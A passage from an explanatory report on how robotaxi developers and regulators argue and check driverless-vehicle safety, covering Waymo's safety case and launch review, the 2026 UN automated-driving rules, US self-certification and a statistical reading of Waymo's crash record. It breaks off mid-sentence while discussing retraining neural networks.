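The 3,000 encounters cannot rule this out. On their own, they show only that joint failures occur fewer than 1,000 times per million encounters, a bound 500 times the limit. Showing directly that the limit is met would take 1.5 million encounters without a joint failure, or 1.5 billion miles. That is more than five times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

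The developer could instead improve each channel until it fails only once in 25,000 encounters. Even with a 5 percent common share, joint failures would then stay at about 2 per million, and testing each channel would take about 75,000 encounters. But someone would still have to show that the share is no higher than 5 percent. Until then, the case does not support its top claim, and the developer should change the vehicle or make a weaker claim.

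The argument itself has two more gaps. The table has no row for a cyberattack, a wrong map or worn brakes, so the developer must add rows for these or explain why they cannot cause a collision here. Even if the evidence supported each of the three statistical limits with 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

### Starting from the goal or from the tests

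The framework that the truck company Aurora published in 2021 starts from the goal, a top claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Beneath it are five claims. The vehicle must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company must keep finding and fixing safety problems, and it must be trustworthy. Aurora presents these claims as a tree in goal structuring notation, a standard set of symbols.

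Starting at the top lets the tree include things no driving test would measure. The claim about a trustworthy company, for example, covers the kind of weak safety culture that investigators found at Uber after the crash in Tempe. However, the framework lists what Aurora has to show but does not include the evidence, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the trucks are safe.

Waymo starts from the tests it already uses. Its top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a pedestrian. Operational hazards arise in the service around it, such as a stranger getting into the car. A single hazard can have several types of remedy. One remedy the paper gives is a driving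 policy that limits speed where something blocks the view, as the parked van does.

For each test method, Waymo then claims that the method's acceptance criterion covers a stated part of the problem. One sub-claim is that the criterion is reasonable, and another is that credible evidence shows the vehicle meets it. Favarò and colleagues describe each criterion for driving behaviour by five features:

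- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the robotaxi or another road user starts the conflict
- whether the test concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the vehicle is working normally or has a fault
- whether the result concerns single events or an overall rate

These features show what each test leaves out. For example, Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver provides no evidence about cases where the robotaxi pulls out in front of a cyclist or has a broken lidar.

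Waymo writes its arguments in ordinary language in a table so that employees can use and maintain them. The columns give the context, the argument, the evidence, its limitations and the counter-arguments. In the van case, one limitation would be that nobody has measured how often pedestrians run. A counter-argument might be that the vehicle could pass vans at walking pace. Waymo uses the counter-arguments column to record the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, so unresolved doubts belong under limitations.

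Waymo also reviews the case as a whole in what it calls a case credibility assessment. Reviewers ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the top goal. They then check whether the evidence is rigorous and covers the relevant conditions. Finally, they check that employees follow the processes the case describes. Building the case on existing tests keeps it close to what the company does, but makes it easier to overlook a hazard that no current test addresses. Waymo maps its tests against the five features for this reason.

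UL 4600 can help with omissions under either approach. It lists the minimum topics for the developer to consider but does not prescribe a format or a particular argument. A reviewer using this list would probably notice that the van case omits maps and cyberattacks. But UL 4600 does not set the target. It defines acceptable risk by the level determined in the safety case itself, so a developer could satisfy the definition with a weak target.

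These approaches must still account for changes in AI models. Lee and colleagues selected 112 studies on safety cases from more than 3,000 search results. They argue that older safety cases relied on fixed specifications and stable designs, while developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. They therefore recommend updating claims and evidence with each version. For example, if a robotaxi developer retrains both sensor channels, the 3,000 clean encounters are evidence about the old software rather than the version now in the vehicle.

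Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, and their worked example is a system for evaluating government tenders, so some of their concerns apply less to robotaxis. For example, a business that uses another company's language model may not know when the model changes, but a robotaxi developer normally decides when to update its own. Their broader advice, to connect each claim to a stated type of argument and evidence, applies equally well to driving.

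### Waymo's launch review

Waymo separates its safety case from its launch decisions. In the safety case, the company explains and challenges its methods for judging safety, while in the launch review it applies those methods to a particular release. Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of responsibility. Each of the twelve criteria has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing result.

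The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the ODD, introducing the software to part of the fleet first, or limiting how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. Suppose it allows 10 million miles, which would include about 10,000 van encounters. Vehicles that meet the target would cause an expected 0.1 collisions over that distance. The expected number would be 0.59 if the common causes were as frequent as feared, and 10 if one pedestrian in 1,000 were invisible to the system.

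A mileage limit reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, but only if the company looks for warning signs before raising the limit. It does not make the vehicle safer per mile. Favarò and colleagues say that close monitoring follows each launch, and that separate reviews check whether the company is ready to operate the service and respond to incidents.

Waymo usually introduces new criteria as background information and may later make them a formal part of the review. This trial period gives engineers time to find errors in a new measure, but it can also give a newly recognised risk less influence on the decision at first.

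The people at all three levels know the system better than any outsider could, but they work for Waymo, which wants to expand. The safety staff who write the case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This separation helps, but it is a weaker safeguard than a review by people whose employer gains nothing from the launch.

### What an audit of the process can show

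In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the case, and interviewed employees to check that teams applied the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and content of assurance cases.

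This is useful evidence because outsiders would otherwise have only Waymo's word that its staff used its published method. An auditor can also find problems that vehicle tests would miss, such as a claim with no owner or evidence not updated after a software change.

But the announcement does not report that TÜV SÜD repeated any tests, judged Waymo's targets or confirmed that the vehicles are safe enough. A developer could follow every procedure in the van case, document the doubt about common causes and still launch a vehicle that misses its target by a factor of six. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

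Waymo also published only a summary of the audit, so readers cannot see whether the auditors found minor problems or how many claims they examined. In a stronger audit, the auditors would trace some of the most important claims to the raw data and repeat part of the analysis. For the van case, the auditors could choose the test pedestrians themselves and run the two sensor channels on the recordings.

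### How safety cases go wrong

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. They left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified.

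A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of good miles could make the same assumption. Those miles are real evidence about common hazards, but little evidence about a fault introduced by last week's software. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", make them shorter, and have the people who know the aircraft write them. For a robotaxi, the perception engineers who know which pedestrians the detector misses would help write the claims about it instead of leaving that to consultants.

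Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Favarò and colleagues cite her concerns that neat tree diagrams can encourage this bias and that developers may write the case after the design is finished. Leveson prefers to start early in the design and look for ways the system could cause harm.

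Waymo responds to this criticism by including columns for limitations and counter-arguments and by using separate authors. These measures probably help, but the same company decides which counter-arguments are serious. Engineers can also combine hazard analysis with a safety case, using Leveson's approach to find the hazards and the case to show what they did about each one. As a further safeguard, a company could pay a separate team to try to refute the case, and could judge that team by the flaws it finds.

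Evidence can also be sound but support a different claim from the one being made. For example, a developer might cite miles driven under human supervision to show that a driverless vehicle is safe, or a per-frame detection rate to show how reliably the system detects objects over whole encounters. Reviewers can catch such errors if each claim and its evidence state their units, conditions and software version.

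Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect. Favarò and colleagues say their 2023 paper covers methods, not results, and the 2025 paper leaves out the targets. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details that could help competitors or attackers, and a regulator can read a confidential case on the public's behalf. But a company could publish its top claims, targets, results and main limitations without revealing its source code. In the van case, one page would be enough to show outsiders that the claim depends on an untested assumption about common causes.

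### UN rules without a numerical pass mark

The rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 make the safety case part of official approval. They consist of two texts with closely matching technical requirements but different legal effects. The first is a UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The second is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the second as a non-binding template, leaving each country to decide whether and how to put it into law.

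The rules cover Level 3 and above. They place five main duties on manufacturers:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning the company's organised process for finding and controlling risks, and have it audited.
2. Submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
3. Test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, and show that the test tools are credible.
4. Monitor vehicles in service and report serious events.
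5. Fit equipment that records safety-related data.

An authority or assessor judges whether the manufacturer's safety case shows that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than checking the vehicle against a maximum crash rate.

This flexibility is reasonable because a fixed test could not cover every ODD and developers could train their systems to pass it. But two authorities might reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One might accept the van case because each channel performed well, while the other might demand proof about common causes of failure. The choice of authority matters because countries that apply the UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked about a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities,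 the UK representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A country receiving the vehicle therefore depends on the skill of the authority that examined it.

Guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence should reduce these differences. The guidance was still a draft in the spring of 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version for a meeting in September. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are the beginning of a regulatory framework rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

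The UN Regulation is also not yet in force. The UN sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect after six months, probably at the end of January 2027, unless more than one fifth of them object. Countries can also notify the UN that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

### Approval before launch

The table compares who has to be convinced before a driverless vehicle goes into service.

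| Place | Check before launch | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A type-approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety management, scenarios and test results | EU rules in force since 2022; the EU is expected to add the UN Regulation |
| United Kingdom | The government authorises vehicles that meet its safety principles | Principles published in draft; full system planned for 2027 |
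| China | Authorities approve vehicles and trials; a mandatory standard will cover Levels 3 and 4 | Standard drafted and awaiting approval in June |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets existing federal standards; some states also require permits | Federal standards for automated driving planned |

In the EU, the authority must judge the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. The EU regulation focuses particularly on simulation results and specifies which data manufacturers must report once the vehicle is in use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a decision before launch, but its "competent and careful driver" standard still depends on principles that the government has published only in draft.

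China helped write the global regulation and plans a stricter national version. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the national standard will have more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), from the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, the standard will also include standardised test scenarios. These will make companies' results easier to compare, but developers will be able to prepare for them, so they cannot replace the safety case.

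The United States does not require federal approval before a company launches an ADS. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no test of whether an ADS can detect a pedestrian. States can add their own conditions. In California, for example, Waymo carries passengers under an authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

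Self-certification lets companies introduce vehicles faster, and a regulator with few specialists may have little to add to a developer's own review. However, nobody outside the company has to look for a weak link before people are exposed to it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and has the 59 collisions per million encounters feared in the van case would hit a pedestrian about once every four weeks, compared with once every 25 weeks at the target rate. A regulator that relied on crash reports would need several months of collisions to be confident the rate was too high, while an approval authority could have questioned the assumption before launch.

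Federal policy may change. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national automated-vehicle strategy (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that it includes plans for federal safety standards, rules for driverless trucks, and interstate freight corridors. Each new standard would still have to go through rulemaking. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case.

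The global regulation could also lead to a federal rule. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it cannot. In 2021, Waymo proposed a smaller first step, in which manufacturers would certify their own safety cases. This would require every company to write a safety case, but it would not guarantee that anyone outside the company examined it.

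### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and some federal standards were written for cars that have them. A manufacturer of such a vehicle can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or conclude that those standards do not apply and certify the vehicle itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that the robotaxi company Zoox petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July 2026, while Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself.

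Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators are examining the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far it depended on Tesla's view that certain standards do not apply. The inquiry is not a finding that the vehicle breaks the rules or is dangerous.

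*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla had since answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but that the public version of its response contained no information. NHTSA can still review the confidential version. Even if it accepts all of Tesla's reasoning, that will settle only whether the Cybercab complies with the existing vehicle standards. Tesla would not have had to show a federal regulator how often the Cybercab fails to stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

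## Reading the crash record

A fleet's crashes show how safe it has been on real roads. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving an ADS. However, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies do not have to report their vehicles' mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so most of the evidence on crash rates comes from one company.

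### Making the comparison fair

Comparing Waymo's total reported crashes per mile with police statistics would make Waymo look worse than it is. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers report much less, and NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries.

Waymo therefore compares only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. For injury crashes, it also corrects the human figure for underreporting. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true number is 100 / 68, or 1.47, times the recorded one. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Some of those crashes also go unreported, so leaving out the correction probably favours the human drivers.

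The location has to match as well. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also need to use the same unit. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers appear to crash 74 percent more often.

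Finally, researchers must choose whether to count all crashes or only those the vehicle caused. Waymo counts all crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report that a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver was seriously hurt, and robotaxi software could have done little to prevent the crash. Counting such crashes avoids arguments about fault, and the figures for human drivers include them too.

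### Waymo's results to June 2026

The table covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The expected number is how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
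| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injury crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injury crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle injury crash | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
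| Injury, single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90–100% |

Waymo publishes percentages and differences for the first three rows, and the counts are calculated from those. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count, divided by the expected number. For example, 3 serious crashes are consistent with a long-run average between 0.62 and 8.77, or 1 to 15 percent of the expected 58. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

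Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, in which the Waymo is usually the vehicle in front.

The newest peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's crashes by type, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the analysis found 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists and 96 percent fewer at intersections. The results have therefore barely changed over nearly five times the distance.

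### An independent count

Waymo's staff wrote that analysis, so a separate count is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They left the human figures unadjusted and read the reports of 736 robotaxi crashes to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

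Over about 50 million miles, that gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the rate was 81 percent lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40 percent less often, but the interval for that result just includes no difference.

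Estimates for the smaller groups are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark, which is stronger evidence if the benchmark is sound.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is a fairer comparison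 for its routes, but it also makes the reduction in crashes look larger.

The main conclusion does not depend on that choice. Across all locations, the IIHS figure for human drivers is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55 percent lower, even though it includes minor injuries that many people would not report to the police. Both analyses still rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports.

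*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. This method cannot show whether robotaxis crash less often, but it can include every company that reports. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes in driverless operation than among human drivers, with a ratio of 0.19 to 0.56 depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For turns across another vehicle's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. Jang classified the reports with a language model that identified the crash type correctly 74 percent of the time. The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two because correcting for the model's errors widens the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

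### Crashes the vehicle caused

For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read the reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Nothing touched the Waymo in two crashes, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four.

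One of those four was the Santa Monica collision with a child. In another, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, and the car ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still prolonged the harm, unlike in the Cruise crash, where the car dragged a pedestrian because it moved after a collision.

Waymo wrote all these reports, which may affect how readers judge them. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had hit the other vehicle. From the companies' descriptions, the language model classified the ADS vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of them. A human reader may do better, but the recorded points of contact are more reliable evidence than the wording.

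Insurance claims provide another check. A third-party liability claim is a demand for compensation from someone who says the insured vehicle caused their loss, so counting these claims comes closer to measuring responsibility than counting all crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first studied 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the follow-up, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

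The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. But the miles studied make up less than a tenth of the current total, and Waymo took part in the research.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same mileage provides much weaker evidence about them. By June 2026, at least two had involved driverless Waymos in the five areas. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Shaban reported that this was the first fatal collision in the country involving a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, according to the federal filing in Platform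 Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing (2025) reported that a second car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, but that total may be incomplete. Its Phoenix figures imply only one such crash, although the Tempe death and the serious injury in Scottsdale both happened in that area. Waymo leaves a crash out until it has the police report, which may explain the difference. Adding one crash to the total would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95 to 93 percent.

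With two fatal crashes, the upper end of the exact 95 percent interval is the average λ at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ = 7.22

The lower end is the average at which two or more would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.24

Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives an estimate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with an interval of 0.09 to 2.66. Three fatal crashes would give an interval of 0.23 to 3.23.

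Teoh and colleagues provide a suitable human rate of 2.2 drivers involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on 4,895 such drivers over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. The national rate of 1.02 is less suitable because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways.

At the human rate, the fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes. It was in two, but the interval still includes the human rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The data therefore do not show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer fatal crashes. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower rate likely, though a system could prevent most injuries and still have a rare failure that causes deaths.

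If Waymo's true rate is a third of the human rate, Waymo would need about 530 million miles in total for an 80 percent chance that the interval falls below the human rate. That is another 260 million miles, or about 65 weeks at 4 million miles a week. If the true reduction were only 20 percent, it would take billions of miles.

More crashes have happened since June. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas in August. Alvarez (2026) writes in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV threw a pedestrian about 9 metres into the Waymo's lane, and he struck the car's left rear side after it had slowed to about 8 km/h. Dallas is outside the five areas, so adding this death to the calculation would require also adding the miles driven there. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix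 injures 3* that a crash in Phoenix on 16 November involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Other vehicles started the two fatal crashes before June. If the fleet caused none in 271 million miles, the rule of three puts the rate of fatal crashes it causes below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Comparing this with human drivers would require judging fault in thousands of human crashes by the same standard.

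### Disputes over the comparison

Critics can object that the average driver is too easy a benchmark and that sober, attentive drivers would be a better one. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but warn that beating the average does not make a vehicle "safe". A stricter benchmark would matter most for deaths. Removing the 28 percent of deaths that Koopman attributes to driving under the influence would lower the human rate from 2.2 to about 1.6, making Waymo's advantage harder to confirm.

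Another dispute is whether Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that it drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because it leaves out freeways on both sides, but a good record on city streets is not evidence that the cars can handle freeways, snow or a new city. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026, and that Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones.

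The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data do not include it. This may bias the comparison against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board who could be hurt. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Among occupied driverless vehicles the share was 44 percent, so empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by 82 percent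 too. This supports the overall result, but the injury figures still overstate how much better the software drives.

Pooling many software versions could hide a decline in the safety of the latest one, but the cumulative totals allow a rough check. Over Waymo's first 170.7 million miles, through December 2025, injury crashes were 82 percent below the benchmark and airbag crashes 83 percent below. If the benchmark per mile stayed the same, the June totals imply reductions of about 82 percent for injury crashes and 79 percent for airbag crashes over the newest 100 million miles. The slightly smaller reduction in airbag crashes could easily be due to chance.

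This rules out a large, lasting decline, but not a brief one. If a faulty version drove 4 million miles in a week at the human injury rate, it would add about 12 injury crashes and lower the overall reduction only from 82 to 81 percent. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each one. It would, so the crash record cannot replace testing before each release.

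Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. One such crash happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. An SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Waymo points out that police data also leave out vehicles that were not touched, so counting them only on its side would be unfair. But if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do, excluding these crashes on both sides favours the robotaxis.

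Delays to emergency services also rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today (2026). It describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays need a separate measure, such as minutes of delay per million miles.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, partly by driving empty between passengers. But at 18 percent of the human injury crash rate, they would have to drive more than 5.5 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

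### Operators without a usable crash rate

Waymo's results do not carry over to other robotaxi companies. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes might have warranted a police report. Cruise had driven little more than 5 million driverless miles when it stopped, which suggests about 8 such crashes per million miles. Around San Francisco, where most of the crashes happened, the rate was 2.4 for human drivers and 1.56 for Waymo. The Cruise estimate is rough, but it is far higher than Waymo's rate.

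Tesla reported two robotaxi injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. It redacts almost all the important details in its reports, including its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders cannot tell who hit whom. Its mileage without a human supervisor is also too small to support a conclusion. At the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have about a 29 percent chance of having none.

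Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Amazon's Zoox and two for the shuttle company May Mobility from August 2025 to mid-March 2026. These counts include crashes with a safety driver on board. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Neither company publishes the mileage needed to calculate injury crash rates.

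In February 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go service announced more than 118 million driverless miles, enough for a useful estimate of its injury crash rate. But the Chinese government does not publish robotaxi crash data, and the researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. Foreign coverage is therefore limited to conspicuous failures, such as a shutdown in Wuhan in April 2026 that left Apollo Go cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and apparently led to several crashes.

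Driverless trucks have no comparable public crash rate either. Their operators have to report crashes but not miles, and a fair benchmark would need data on human-driven heavy trucks on the same freeways. Waymo's record covers passenger cars on city streets, so it provides neither the truck mileage nor the benchmark.

Driver-assistance figures cannot fill these gaps, because they measure the driver and the software together. Drivers correct some of the software's mistakes, but the way they use it may also cause some crashes. IIHS notes that supervising a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. According to Audacy, federal regulators are investigating dozens of reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road while using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system. Crash counts would miss any such mistakes that drivers corrected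 in time.

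## Keeping the case true after launch

A fleet can drive for months before its crash record shows that it has become less safe, so the developer also monitors the individual claims in the safety case. A claim that was true at launch can become false because road crews close lanes, people in a new district may cross the street differently, and every software release changes the vehicle.

### Indicators tied to claims

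A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity tied to one claim, with an alarm threshold that signals when the claim may no longer be true. For example, engineers assumed in the safety case for the parked van that at most one pedestrian in 1,000 runs out. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters the van scene about 4,000 times, so at that rate it should encounter about four runners a week. If engineers set the alarm at ten, chance alone will trigger it in about 0.8 percent of weeks, or about once every two years.

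Now suppose that one pedestrian in 200 runs. The fleet would see about 20 runners a week, and the alarm would have a 99.5 percent chance of going off in the first week. Collisions would reveal the problem much more slowly. The robotaxi hits 1 in 200 of the people who run, which works out to 25 collisions per million encounters, or one every ten weeks on average.

| Claim | Indicator | Alarm | What the indicator misses |
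|---|---|---|---|
| At most one pedestrian in 1,000 runs out | Runners per week | 10 or more | Runners the vehicle never detects |
| Each sensor channel fails to report at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | Encounters in which only the other channel reports the pedestrian | 10 or more per week | Pedestrians that both channels miss |
| The vehicle slows down beside parked vans | Speed when passing a van | Any pass above the limit | Vans the vehicle never detects |

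The last column is a problem for any indicator that relies on the vehicle's own perception. When both sensor channels miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree, so no alarm goes off. The van case was already weakest on this point. Engineers can reduce the problem by later running a larger model on the recordings, which can use images from after the pedestrian came into full view. They also need evidence from outside the company, such as complaints, traffic citations and footage from other people's cameras.

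### From an event to a new release

An alarm or a reported event starts a loop:

1. Engineers reconstruct what happened and identify the claim it contradicts.
2. They find the cause and look for other situations in which it could do harm.
3. They change the software, the map, the ODD or the instructions to remote staff.
4. They show that the change works and has made nothing else worse.
5. They release it in stages, update the safety case and keep watching the indicator.

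The fourth step is much harder for a neural network than for ordinary code. A programmer can add a rule that applies only when a school bus is flashing its lights, and a reviewer can see that the rule does nothing elsewhere. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for every scene. If w stands for the weights, Δ for a small change to them and f(x, w) for the network's score in scene x, then

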